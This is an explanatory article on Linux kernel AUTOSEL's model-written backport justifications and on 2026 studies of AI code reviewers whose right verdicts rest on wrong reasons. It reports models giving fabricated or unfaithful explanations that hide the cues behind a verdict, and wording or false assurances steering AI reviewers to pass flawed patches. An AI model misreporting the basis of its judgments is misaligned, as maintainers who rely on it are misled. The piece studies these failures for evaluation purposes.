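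Levin's position is consistent. If he uses only the yes or no, a false reason cannot mislead him, and an AUTOSEL email is a proposal that others can reject, as somebody did in time here. But the explanation also went to people who did not know that Levin had not read it, in an email that carried his sign-off for the patch. Limonciello's message established that AMD users needed the fix, but not that it was safe for 6.15. When Machek asked whether "may fix a problem" had become the only criterion for the stable trees, Limonciello replied that the patch definitely did fix one.

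Biederman asked for a clear label on machine-written explanations, because this one sounded like a person impatient for a backport. Levin called that a fair point, promised to put "LLM Analysis:" before future explanations, and said he would look into the broken links.

Levin's other response helped less. In his first short reply, he had added Biederman to the list of people whose patches AUTOSEL skips. Machek thought this meant ignoring people who complain. Tarreau explained that AUTOSEL would skip Biederman's patches, not his complaints, but Machek replied that Biederman had not written this patch. The filter checks a patch's author and sign-offs, and Biederman appeared in neither, so it would not have prevented this email to him. According to Levin, the maintainers of XFS, a file system, are the only ones who mostly keep their whole subsystem out of AUTOSEL, and the others choose not to.

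### Machek's accusation

On 8 July, Machek started a separate thread about Levin, whose subject line began *Sasha Levin is halucinating, non human entity, has no ethics*. He assumed that a person of that name existed, but complained that a language model had written some of the emails and that they weren't labelled as such. He wrote that arguing with a model wasted everyone's time, and asked whether the mailing list needed rules for bots.

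Shuah Khan answered for the project's Code of Conduct Committee. As she understood it, Levin was sending patches prepared with a model's help and discussing them himself. She asked Machek for examples of ignored feedback and told him to make amends. She also said people had to follow the agreed rules of conduct before anyone drew up rules for bots. Jonathan Corbet, whose report on Levin's talk described how AUTOSEL works, thought developers probably did need to discuss the role of language models, but he objected to doing it through an attack on a colleague.

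Machek replied to Khan that Levin was not checking the model's output before sending it. Machek was right about this explanation, by Levin's own account. He also claimed that Levin signs patches without checking them and that they then go into the kernel. The case does not support that claim, because it ended before the patch reached 6.15. His three examples of ignored feedback date from 2020 and 2021, years before AUTOSEL used language models. They may support a complaint about how Levin handles feedback, but they are not evidence about false explanations.

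### The mistakes in the patch

On 9 July, about 41 hours after the proposal, Wysocki asked the stable maintainers to drop the patch because he had found a problem he had overlooked. When the system woke, the patch turned swap on before the devices were running again, including any disk that held the swap area. Later that day Wysocki posted a correction that moved the call that turns swap on to after the devices had woken up. He added that Limonciello's message had not even mentioned the new order. Limonciello checked the code and agreed.

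The next day, Wysocki removed another early call from the error path in the suspend code. It was also unnecessary, because a later function turns swap on anyway. He then removed the kexec call as redundant (Wysocki, 2025, *kexec_core*), just after fixing an older mistake in the same code, a jump that skipped the function that wakes the devices. Until that fix, the kexec call was needed because nothing else in that branch would have turned swap back on after a failed suspend.

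Limonciello made these mistakes, not AUTOSEL, and Wysocki approved the patch without the model's explanation. The mistakes would have been in version 6.16 even if nobody had proposed a backport. The proposal may have helped reveal the first one, which Wysocki reported in the argument that followed.

The effects of the missing call in the hibernation code took longer to show up. Developers in the kernel's graphics tree had added a step to hibernation that frees some shared memory after the prepare stage, which made problems much more likely. Their tree did not yet contain Limonciello's patch, so the symptoms appeared only after a merge brought the two changes together around the end of July. Todd Brandt, a developer at Intel, reported the problem. On 10 September Wysocki, in *PM*, restored the call with a one-line patch he described as "super-urgent". Limonciello was surprised, because his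 own patch had gone through stress testing before he submitted it.

Waiting one release cycle, as Limonciello had planned, would probably not have been enough to catch this mistake. A nine-week cycle starting on 26 June would have ended on 28 August, 13 days before Wysocki's fix. Wysocki marked that fix for version 6.16 and later, which suggests that 6.15 never received the faulty patch.

The repairs caused new problems. Hybrid sleep saves a copy of memory to disk, as hibernation does, and then suspends the computer instead of switching it off. Both steps now turned swap off, so Limonciello wrote a patch, dated 25 September, to turn it on again between them. A day later, Wysocki reported another problem with the same pair of calls.

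On 25 October, Askar Safin reported that his computer logged a kernel warning every time he hibernated it. He had traced the warning to the urgent fix of 10 September. That fix made hibernation turn swap off early, but a later step ran `dpm_suspend_start()`, which tried to turn it off again. The kernel treated the second attempt as an error.

On 28 October Wysocki posted a patch that replaced the simple switch with a counter. The first call to turn swap off does so and sets the counter to 1, and a second such call raises it to 2. Each call to turn swap on lowers the counter by 1, and swap comes back on only when the counter reaches 0. This let Wysocki remove Limonciello's workaround for hybrid sleep. Swap also stayed off throughout hibernation, as it had before the original patch deleted that one line.

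## How often does a right verdict rest on a wrong reason?

The swap patch shows that a false justification can pass unread, but not how often this happens. To measure that, researchers need patches with known defects, so that they can score a reviewer's diagnosis separately from its verdict. Four groups did this in 2026. Their results suggest that when good tools rightly flag a patch, they give the wrong diagnosis between one time in seven and one time in three. Weaker models do much worse.

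### Scoring the reason separately

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, gave the verdict-diagnosis gap its name and built a test set, MalPR-Bench, to measure it. The set contains 89 unsafe pull requests and 50 safe ones from 44 projects. A pull request is a patch that somebody submits through a site such as GitHub. For each unsafe one, the researchers wrote down in advance which vulnerability a reviewer should find, which facts in the code prove it, and which other findings earn no credit. Each review then gets four scores of 0 or 1:

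- V is 1 if the review blocks the pull request.
- I is 1 if the review identifies the target vulnerability. It has to state what behaviour the flaw affects, which security condition is missing or broken, and what the consequence is. "Authorisation issue" is too vague.
- E is 1 if I is 1 and the review also backs its diagnosis with correct facts and locations in the code.
- A = V ∧ I ∧ E, so A is 1 only if the other three are. The researchers call this an attributable block.

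One of their real cases shows how the scores can differ. An automation platform lets AI agents pause a task until a person approves the next step. A pull request added a way to resume a paused task. The user's request includes the project in the web address and the task's identifier in the body. The server checks that the user has access to the project, then fetches the task from a store that the pull request doesn't change. The store never checks whether the task belongs to that project. Anyone who obtains the identifier of another project's task can therefore resume it, read its conversation and approve the pending action in place of the person who should decide.

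CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial AI reviewer, blocked this pull request because of how the browser displays secrets. V is 1, but I, E and A are all 0. The developers could fix the display, resubmit the patch and still have the vulnerability.

A review that explained how the store ignores the project would score I = 1. To score E = 1, it would also have to point to the lookup, show that the user controls the identifier, and cite code showing that the store should return only tasks from the user's own project. If it did all this in a comment without blocking the pull request, V and A would still be 0.

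In this study, a wrong reason is any reason other than the target vulnerability, so it can still be true. CodeRabbit's complaint about secrets, for example, may have been valid. If so, the block was reasonable, though the review missed a worse problem.

Two language models proposed the I and E scores without knowing which tool had written each review. Two people then worked together to settle every disagreement between the models and check some of the agreements, so nobody knows how often two people working separately would have given the same score.

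### How large the gap is for two reviewers

Chen and colleagues also built their own reviewer, PRGuard, and compared it with CodeRabbit on 31 of the unsafe pull requests. For this comparison, PRGuard used DeepSeek v4-pro. CodeRabbit blocked 24 pull requests and PRGuard blocked 22, but PRGuard identified 22 of the target vulnerabilities and CodeRabbit only 16. CodeRabbit gave the wrong reason for eight of its 24 blocks, or a third.

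The difference was greatest where the code was missing a check. Both tools blocked 9 of these 14 pull requests, but PRGuard identified 9 of the vulnerabilities and CodeRabbit only 3. Missing checks are hard to diagnose because no line of code contains the mistake. A reviewer has to work out that a check belongs there, often by finding similar code that has one.

However, 12 of the 31 cases are vulnerabilities that PRGuard itself discovered. The researchers began with about 890 changes from the histories of real projects and narrowed them down to about 80. PRGuard, using GPT-5.5, blocked 19 of these. The researchers confirmed 14 by reading the source code and wrote working attacks for 12. The comparison looks very different once these 12 are separated from the rest:

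| Cases | Reviewer | Blocked (V) | Identified (I) | Backed with evidence (E) | All three (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 | PRGuard | 22 | 22 | 20 | 19 |
| All 31 | CodeRabbit | 24 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 12 found by PRGuard | PRGuard | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 found by PRGuard | CodeRabbit | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Other 19 | PRGuard | 12 | 12 | 10 | 9 |
| Other 19 | CodeRabbit | 14 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

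On the other 19 cases, the two tools identified the same number of vulnerabilities, but CodeRabbit had more attributable blocks. Two of its 14 blocks had the wrong reason, compared with 6 of 10 among PRGuard's finds.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the 12 cases favour the GPT-5.5 version of PRGuard. The DeepSeek version, which they present as an independent test, is only partly independent because both versions collect evidence and test candidate vulnerabilities in the same way. The researchers also discarded changes with no similar, protected code to compare them with, and PRGuard relies on such comparisons. Nine of the 14 cases with a missing check come from this set too. The results are therefore weak evidence that PRGuard is the better reviewer.

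The 12 vulnerabilities are stronger evidence that the gap matters in practice. They were previously unknown and affected five widely used projects. One let anyone who registered an account on a website read other users' password-reset messages and take over the administrator's account. In six of the 12 cases, CodeRabbit raised an alarm but pointed the developers to the wrong place.

CodeRabbit identified none of the 7 vulnerabilities whose proof was outside the files that the pull request changed, against 16 of 24 where the proof was in the changed files. Letting a model search the whole project may not fix this. Chen and colleagues gave a commercial Codex agent full access to the project for three cases in which the proof was in similar code elsewhere, with no direct link to the change. It blocked the change in four of six runs, but never for the right reason. The agent identified three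 of four vulnerabilities when the proof was elsewhere in a changed file. These are only seven hand-picked cases, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how often it occurs.

### Right reasons without a block, and blocks on safe code

Sometimes a reviewer diagnoses a vulnerability correctly but still reaches the wrong verdict. Chen and colleagues made 37 of the unsafe pull requests by undoing part of a real security fix, so the changed lines show the removal of a protection. With GPT-5.5, PRGuard identified the vulnerability in all 37 but blocked only 26, because it blocks only when a separate step confirms the flaw. A project that merged everything PRGuard did not block would let in 11 vulnerabilities that its reviews had identified.

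The full set of test cases that PRGuard had not found itself contains 63 unsafe pull requests:

| PRGuard's model | Blocked | Identified | All three | Safe controls wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43 of 63 | 54 of 63 | 41 of 63 | 5 of 50 |
| DeepSeek v4-pro | 49 of 63 | 52 of 63 | 44 of 63 | 4 of 50 |

As with AUTOSEL's proposals, most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. If 10 in every 1,000 pull requests were unsafe, only about one in eleven of the DeepSeek version's blocks would be right. The real share could be higher, because all the safe controls are complete security fixes, which a reviewer may find more suspicious than ordinary changes.

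CodeRabbit blocked none of the safe controls, but it reviewed only six. A tool that wrongly blocks one safe change in ten would still pass all six about half the time.

PRGuard's verdicts also changed more often than its diagnoses between runs. When the DeepSeek version reviewed 44 unsafe pull requests a second time, its verdict changed on 11, while whether it identified the vulnerability changed on only 3. A project that acts on the verdict from one run is relying on the less stable part of the review.

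### The right type of bug, in the wrong place

Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, give an example in which a model finds a use-after-free bug but puts it in the wrong place. Slightly shortened, the code reads:

```
void cache_remove(cache_t *cache, int key) {
    /* removes key from index only */
    ...
}

void evict_entry(cache_t *cache, int key) {
    entry_t *e = cache_lookup(cache, key);
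    if (!e) return;
    cache_remove(cache, key);    /* removes entry e */
    if (--e->refs == 0) {
        free(e->name);
        free(e);
    }
    audit_log("evicted %d: %s", key, e->name);
}
```

Each entry in the cache has a name and a count of how many parts of the program still use the entry. `evict_entry` removes an entry from the cache's index and lowers the entry's count by one. If the count reaches zero, the function frees the name and then the entry. The last line writes the name to a log, even if the function has just freed it.

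The model correctly reported a use-after-free, but its explanation was wrong. Its explanation was that `cache_remove` frees the entry and the next line, which lowers the count, uses the freed memory. `cache_remove` only takes the key out of the index and frees nothing. The comment next to the call, "removes entry e", is out of date.

A developer who trusted this explanation might lower the count before calling `cache_remove`. The program would still free the name and then log it. The actual fix is to write the log message before freeing anything.

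To find out how common such errors are, two security experts checked explanations from four models for 64 pairs of functions. One function in each pair has a known use-after-free bug and the other is the patched version.

| Model | Right verdicts | Vulnerable functions flagged (calculated) | Right type named | Patched functions flagged | Both versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 69% | 16% | 49% | 44% |
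| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 56% | 13% | 38% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 64% | 13% | 46% | 42% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 46% | 66% | 3% | 74% | 58% |

The second column of figures follows from the others. Half the functions are vulnerable, so the share of right verdicts is the average of the share of vulnerable functions flagged and the share of patched functions cleared. GPT-5.5 gave the right verdict on 60 percent of all functions and cleared 51 percent of the patched ones, so it flagged about 69 percent of the vulnerable ones (60 = (69 + 51) / 2). It named the right type of bug in only 16 percent of the vulnerable functions.

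The models' verdicts were barely better than chance, so many of the right ones were probably luck. A model that flags both versions of a function will be right about one of them, whatever reason it gives. This large gap is therefore a poor guide to reviewers that can usually tell vulnerable code from safe code. Judging explanations by type is also a rough test, because it may fail a good explanation that uses a related label and pass the false explanation of the cache bug.

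The experts also looked for claims that nobody could verify from the code the models had seen, such as what a function does when its code was not included. Between 19 and 34 percent of responses relied on such claims. In one, Sonnet 5 judged a piece of kernel code safe because of a supposed convention about how the kernel calls it. This is partly a result of the test, in which the models saw only selected functions and could not look anything up. A model with access to the whole project could check the convention, though it might not.

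Some figures in the paper's text don't match its results table. The text says that models flagged both versions in "up to 80%" of pairs, but the highest figure in the table is 58 percent. The figure can't be 80 percent, because no model flagged more than 74 percent of the patched functions. The text also says that claims based on outside knowledge, such as known CVEs, were wrong 55 to 61 percent of the time. The table has an error rate for only one model, Sonnet 5, which used outside knowledge in 44 percent of its responses and was wrong in 61 percent of those claims. The other models almost never used outside knowledge. The abstract says that about 60 percent of correct vulnerability verdicts come with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but the table has no matching figure.

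### What two other studies found

*Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 114 vulnerabilities and their patches. The models also received the surrounding code, including the functions that call the vulnerable one. Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3 percent) had the wrong root cause. The share was 34.6 percent when the prompt didn't name the type of bug to look for and 26.1 percent when it did.

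In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable but blamed a call to `sprintf`, which writes text without checking its length. The real bug was in an earlier call to `strncpy`, which the model described as "good practice" but which could read past the end of its source.

The 30 percent is close to CodeRabbit's one in three, but the two figures measure different things. Lu and colleagues' 2,394 correct verdicts must also include correct "safe" verdicts, because the ten models, with two prompts each, saw vulnerable code only 2,280 times. Most of the models are fairly old, and the ten together got only 52.5 percent of verdicts right, so luck plays a large part here as well. GPT-5 graded the diagnoses. When people checked 400 of its grades, they disagreed with 9 percent of the "wrong" grades and 1.5 percent of the "right" ones. Errors of that size would not change the overall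 result much.

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026; not the group that compared backporting tools) provides a better test of current models. Its test set, SecPRBench, has 265 real changes that introduced vulnerabilities into nine projects, including Firefox, OpenSSL and curl. The models received the change, its message and the whole repository, but no hint that anything was wrong. They only had to list problems, not give a verdict. A report earned credit if at least one listed problem identified the target vulnerability and correctly explained its root cause.

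| Model | Right diagnosis | Only other problems reported | Nothing reported | Share of reports without the right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 207 | 53 | 5 | 20% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 202 | 49 | 14 | 20% |
| GLM 5.3 | 198 | 66 | 1 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 196 | 63 | 6 | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 157 | 100 | 8 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 148 | 76 | 41 | 34% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 147 | 76 | 42 | 34% |
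| MiniMax M3 | 86 | 126 | 53 | 59% |

Grok 4.6 reported some problem in 98 percent of these changes and correctly diagnosed the flaw in 78 percent. In 68 percent of the cases where a model failed to identify the flaw, it reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described a different mechanism. For example, a nine-line change to curl left a pointer to memory that the program frees when a connection closes. All eight models reported a problem in the right file, but four reported that the program failed to free the memory, which is almost the opposite of the real bug, and the three GPT models reported a logic error.

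Counting any report as an alarm makes the models' verdicts look better than they are. The models also reported problems in most of the repaired versions, and the test does not show how many of those reports were false alarms. But the best models' diagnoses are far better than those in the other studies, and newer models seem to be narrowing the gap. GPT-6 Sol found 58 vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, and missed only four that GPT-5.6 Sol had found.

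Like CodeRabbit, the models did worse when the flaw was spread out. On average, a single model found about seven in ten vulnerabilities involving one file and fewer than four in ten involving five or more. The models were also worse at finding logic errors than memory bugs. The kernel's mistakes with swap, where a harmless-looking deletion in one function affected another, are closer to the kind the models were worse at finding.

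A maintainer who reads only the first problem in each report would get less from these reports than you would expect from the table. The first problem Grok listed was the right one in only 46 to 56 percent of cases. This figure is a range because the grader's notes do not always show which problem received credit.

Claude Opus 5.5 graded the reports and was also one of the models under test. This overlap probably made little difference, since an older grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with it on 96.9 percent of the reports. The researchers checked 25 of the disagreements by hand and agreed with Opus in 21.

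### Reviewers that have to show their work

PRGuard tries to ensure that right verdicts rest on right reasons by separating the search for vulnerabilities from the test of whether they exist. Before any model reads the change, an ordinary program collects related code, including callers and similar functions. A model then describes what the change does, without yet suggesting a flaw. Next, PRGuard looks for more evidence in the project, guided partly by 21 patterns drawn from earlier vulnerabilities. The model proposes specific vulnerabilities, and a separate call to the model tests each one against the code. A fixed rule then blocks the change if the test confirms a vulnerability, comments if some of the proof is missing, and otherwise approves the change.

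Chen and colleagues compared this process with a version given only the changed lines, using the 19 cases from project histories that PRGuard had not found itself. With GPT-5.5, the full process raised the number of vulnerabilities identified only from 13 to 14, but doubled the number backed with evidence from 6 to 12. With DeepSeek, the figures rose from 10 to 12 and from 6 to 10. The extra steps mostly added evidence for vulnerabilities the models could already identify. Several things changed at once, so the comparison cannot show which step helped.

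Lu and colleagues tried to train a model, DAGVul, to reason better. It writes its analysis as numbered steps, and each step must name the earlier steps it depends on. For instance, it cannot conclude that a buffer overflows before it has stated the buffer's size and where the data comes from. DAGVul has only 8 billion parameters, but it scored 78.9 percent on a measure that combines how many vulnerabilities a model explains with how many of its explanations are right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 76.1 percent when the prompt named the type of bug.

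Hu and colleagues change the form of the model's answer without changing the model. Their system, VERA, makes the model fill in a structured record with four parts: the variables and memory operations involved, the state of each piece of memory at every step, the types of bug present, and the verdict. The record marks memory as unallocated, allocated or freed, so a use-after-free appears as an access to memory marked as freed.

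For the cache example, the model's record lists `cache_remove` as an operation that frees `e`. The record omits both real calls to `free` and the final use of `e->name`. These mistakes are easy to overlook in prose, but a program can find them by comparing the record with the code.

VERA makes eight checks, six of them mainly with ordinary code. To test them, the researchers took records written by Sonnet 5, put errors into them on purpose and counted how many each check caught. The ranges cover five types of bug and, where a model does the checking, three different models:

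| What VERA checks | Mainly done by | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Does the record list the right variables and operations? | Ordinary code | 53–68% |
| Does any claim rely on an assumption from outside the code? | A model | 20–100% |
| Does every step belong to a path the record has declared? | Ordinary code | 100% |
| Does the record rely on code that can never run? | Ordinary code | 44–91% |
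| Does the trace leave out operations on a variable it follows? | Ordinary code | 59–71% |
| Does each change of state follow from an operation in the code? | Ordinary code | 100% |
| Does the record track different pointers to the same memory? | A model | 17–100% |
| Does the verdict follow from the rest of the record? | Ordinary code, with some help from a model | 100% |

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the researchers designed each planted error to suit one particular check. They argue that the errors are realistic because nearly all the problems three other models found in real records fit the same eight categories. The paper's text gives 91.5 percent for the check on missing operations, but its table gives 59 to 71 percent. The wide ranges for outside assumptions and pointers come from differences between models. Mistral's model caught nearly all the planted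 assumptions, while GPT-4.1 caught fewer than half.

In one real record, Sonnet 5 showed a pointer being set to null and used in the next step, yet marked the code as free of null-pointer errors. VERA detected the contradiction. A model asked to judge the analysis as a whole found no error and praised it for tracing all the relevant pointers.

The study's most prominent result is that such a judge misses 87 percent of the errors VERA detects. But the paper reports no human check of whether these are real errors. The judge also evaluated a model's free-form explanation, while VERA evaluated a record that the same model wrote in response to a different prompt, so some of the errors in the record may not have been in the explanation.

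Another table in the paper suggests a figure lower than 87 percent. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, both methods found an error in 32 percent of cases and disagreed in 61 percent. Even if VERA alone found the error in every disagreement, the judge would have missed 61 / (61 + 32), or 66 percent, of the errors VERA found. The same calculation gives at most 78 percent for DeepSeek and 59 percent for Mistral. The 87 percent may be a share of failed checks rather than of explanations.

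It is also unclear how many of VERA's flags matter. The paper's comparisons imply that VERA found an error in at least 91 percent of records, and each type of error was about as common with right verdicts as with wrong ones. For example, the list of variables and operations had errors in 51 percent of records with a right verdict and 48 percent of those with a wrong one. Hu and colleagues conclude that a right verdict is no sign of sound reasoning. They may be right, but the same result would appear if many flags concerned minor omissions that do not affect the diagnosis. Because VERA flags at least nine records in ten, a maintainer could not use its flags to decide which explanations to distrust. VERA is more useful for showing which claim to check first, especially when a record contradicts itself.

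Commercial security tools have had mixed results. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol detected 8.3 percentage points fewer of the SecPRBench vulnerabilities in OpenAI's Codex Security than in the ordinary Codex tool, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code raised Claude Opus 5.5's score by 7.7 points, at about ten times the cost. It also found six vulnerabilities that all eight models had missed on their own. But the report for each one listed more than a dozen problems, so a maintainer would still have had to work out which was the vulnerability.

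## Why do false justifications sound right?

*AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that clear writing used to be a fair sign of careful analysis in a vulnerability report. Language models have weakened that link because they write equally clearly whether or not they have traced the bug. When a model lacks a fact, it tends to supply whatever usually appears in that position. This is why the false diagnosis of the naming driver is plausible.

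### The stated reason may not be the real one

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the decision, whether or not the explanation is true. Suppose a model recommends the naming-driver patch only because the commit message contains a `Fixes:` line and the word "overwrites", but justifies the recommendation by writing, correctly, that a length of 255 does not fit into 32 bytes. A maintainer who reads this would expect the model to recognise the next missing length check too, but it may not if the next commit message lacks those cues.

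Researchers test whether an explanation gives the real reasons for a model's answer by changing something in the input that should not matter. They then see whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the change. Nobody can tell this from reading a single explanation. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) and *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) made the method well known. The second paper applied it to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers added hints at an answer to the questions, and models often switched to the hinted answer but gave other reasons for it. The rates from such tests do not carry over to patch review. They also depend on how researchers decide whether an explanation acknowledges the hint, a problem that *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) addresses.

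Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on vulnerability detection in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*. They gave eight models the same code and changed only the words around it. In one test, they described the code's author as either a principal security engineer who had worked at Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown vulnerabilities, or a newly hired junior developer. In other tests, they changed the task description or added an earlier verdict of "safe" or "vulnerable".

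All eight models changed some of their verdicts. When alarming words changed a verdict from "safe" to "vulnerable", the model often failed to identify the actual vulnerability. In those cases, the words had produced the verdict, and the model cited some other defect as the reason. However, the models had only ten words for each explanation, so the test cannot show whether a longer explanation would have mentioned the author.

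Another sign comes from the structured records that Hu and colleagues made models fill in. When models wrongly flagged safe functions, the most common failure, at 82 percent, was a verdict that did not follow from the rest of the record. Either something other than the recorded steps produced those verdicts, or the models filled in the records carelessly.

*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) forced a fact-checking model to give wrong verdicts and examined about 50 of its justifications. The errors included faulty logic, invented facts, evidence picked to fit the verdict, and arguments that supported the opposite verdict. A careful reader can spot a justification that contradicts its verdict, but the other errors look like ordinary arguments until somebody checks the facts. Ordinary models may behave differently, because this one fills in missing words over several passes instead of writing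 from left to right.

### Models repeat what the patch message claims

A model hardly needs the code to sort patches by purpose. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) compared the labels that models and people gave to the purpose of a commit, measuring agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Models given only the commit message scored between 0.68 and 0.74, about as well as when they were also given the changed lines.

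A strong model can also label a commit almost as well without its message. In *Detecting Multiple Semantic Concerns in Tangled Code Commits* (2026), adding the message to the changed lines lowered GPT-4.1's average error only from 0.18 to 0.16, while a small model trained for the task improved more. The label therefore does not show whether the model worked from the code or from the author's description of it. The explanation may not show this either, because a message restated in technical terms looks much like an analysis.

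This does no harm while the description is right. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) found that comments helped models repair bugs. Even without comments on how the code works, the number of exact repairs was 91 percent higher than for a model trained without comments. But comments generated from the buggy version didn't help and sometimes made things worse, because they described the mistake as the intended behaviour. The out-of-date comment in the cache example probably misled a model in the same way.

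Shahriar and colleagues compared how often models flagged the same code after reassuring and alarming wording. Their measure of susceptibility averaged 33.2 percent when the wording described the task, 23.5 percent when it described an earlier verdict and 18.4 percent when it described the author. Alarming wording made models flag both vulnerable and safe code more often, by nearly equal amounts, so their accuracy did not improve. The effect was up to twice as large for vulnerabilities that require an understanding of the code as for those with a recognisable pattern. Some models reacted in the opposite direction to wording about the author or the earlier verdict.

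Patch messages usually contain more specific claims, such as that a certain check exists. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested such claims with eleven model configurations from four vendors. The models judged vulnerable functions and their patched versions using notes from an analysis program, some of which the researchers had falsified. In one function, the fix added a test for negative values of the index `pps_id`. According to the false note for the old version, line 12 already checked for this, but that line contained only `return -1;`.

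False assurances like this one had a different effect from false alarms, which claimed that a patched function still lacked its check. The table gives results for the first four configurations. In each pair of columns, the true and false notes concern the same operations:

| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged, true notes | With false assurances | Patched functions cleared, true notes | With false alarms |
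|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

The results for deepseek-v4-pro come from fewer than 30 functions of each kind. False assurances significantly reduced detection in four of seven further models, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven models.

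The models' answers suggest that they often accepted false assurances without checking them. When given a note that a check was missing, a model typically went to the operation and found the check. When given a note that the check existed, it more often repeated the note and moved on. Deepseek-chat disputed 80 percent of the false alarms but only 28 percent of the false assurances. When the researchers asked it in a separate request to verify each claim, it refuted 79 percent of the false alarms and 76 percent of the false assurances, so it could usually recognise a false assurance but had not looked for the check in its earlier answers.

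A program wrote these notes, not a patch author, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about patch messages. But patch messages contain many assurances, and so do model-written justifications, such as the claim that the swap patch removed "now-redundant" calls. Such a claim gives readers little reason to look at the deleted lines.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with real pull requests. The researchers, a different group from the two Yang teams in earlier sections, built CRBugBench from bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. It has 1,000 tasks from 98 public projects and 800 from a large company's private code. They read 20 tasks closely and found cases where agents relied on misleading descriptions or comments.

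Agents also did worse on pull requests that fixed bugs than on those that added features. After adjustment for size and other differences, their odds of finding a bug were 0.52 times as high in fixes. An agent that found 60 percent of the bugs in new features, for example, would find about 44 percent in fixes. The researchers suspect that agents concentrate on whether the fix works and overlook what else it breaks. This would matter for AUTOSEL, because it looks for fixes.

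Wording does not always affect models. Liu and Gao cite a test with 100 samples in which misleading comments made no significant difference to frontier models. Still, wording influences models often enough that someone submitting a bad patch could exploit it to get the patch accepted.

### The deciding facts are often in another file

A model given only the naming-driver patch has no information about how callers in an old kernel handle an error. It can still write that they handle it properly, because callers usually do.

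The obvious remedy is to give the model access to the repository. According to *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026), Anthropic gave its review agents wider access after finding that they needed it to detect a critical bug.

*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often reviewers need more than the patch. Eighty engineers checked review comments on 200 pull requests and recorded how much code each comment required. Of the 1,505 valid comments, 754 required only the changed lines, 518 required the rest of the file, and 233 required other files or information about the pull request.

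The researchers then tested five models with and without additional code. With only the patch, its title and its description, GPT-5.2 found 51 percent of the issues visible in the changed lines and 43 percent of those that required wider context. Qwen3-Coder found 34 and 18 percent, respectively. A model can find an issue in code it has not seen because the description sometimes helps and a guess about unseen code is sometimes right.

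Giving the models more code did not reliably help. When a search program added three similar pieces of code, GPT-5.2 found slightly fewer of the issues that required wider context, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found slightly more or the same number, depending on the search method. When Sonnet could explore the repository through Claude Code, the share of its comments that matched a known issue rose from 9 to 40 percent, but the share of known issues it found fell from 43 to 10 percent. For GPT-5.2, the share of matching comments rose only slightly, and it found just 3 percent of the known issues.

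One weakness of these comparisons is that the five tested models were among those that first suggested 1,114 of the 1,505 comments. The overall figure of 10 percent for Sonnet also cannot be right, because the paper gives at least 12 percent for each of the three kinds of issue. The correct figure would be about 14 percent, which is still a large fall.

In CRBugBench, newer agents all had the whole repository, and their odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high if it was visible in the changed lines. An agent that found half of the other bugs would therefore find about 72 percent of the visible ones. In the private code, 23 percent of the bugs were visible, compared with 46 percent in the public projects, and agents' detection rates were up to 25.5 percent lower on the private code. Visibility explained a fifth of this gap, so the private projects were harder for other reasons too.

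Agents with full access also ran little code. Yang, He and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 ran code in 9.7 percent of its turns and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9 percent. Both spent most of their turns reading and searching. A justification from such an agent can cite the right caller and line number and still be wrong about what happens when the code runs.

### A list of criteria becomes a list of claims

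The kernel's documentation requires, among other rules, that a patch in the stable trees be obviously correct and tested, not exceed 100 lines with context, and fix a real bug that bothers people. Theoretical problems do not qualify unless somebody explains how they could be exploited.

Maintainers use these rules as conditions to check. For a model that has to justify a backport, they can also serve as an outline, with a supporting sentence for each rule. The naming-driver patch shows how easy such sentences are to write:

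| Rule | Sentence that appears to satisfy it | What somebody would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously correct | "This is a straightforward bounds check." | Whether callers in the old tree can handle the error |
| Tested | "The fix has been reviewed and tested." | Who ran it, on which version and with what input |
| At most 100 lines | "The change is small and contained." | The number of lines, and separately what else the change affects |
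| A real bug that bothers people | "This prevents memory corruption for users." | Whether a user reported it or a reproducer triggers it |

A model could write the whole middle column after reading only the patch message, although the message doesn't support the sentence about testing. The third sentence also goes beyond its rule, which limits only the length. AUTOSEL's justification for the swap patch made similar claims about correctness, size and testing.

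The idea that models treat the rules as an outline is inferred from such wording, and no published study has tested it with the stable-tree rules. A model would also write a justification of this form for a patch that meets every rule, so the form alone proves nothing. A proper test would give models patches that each break one known rule and count how often the models claim that the patch satisfies that rule.

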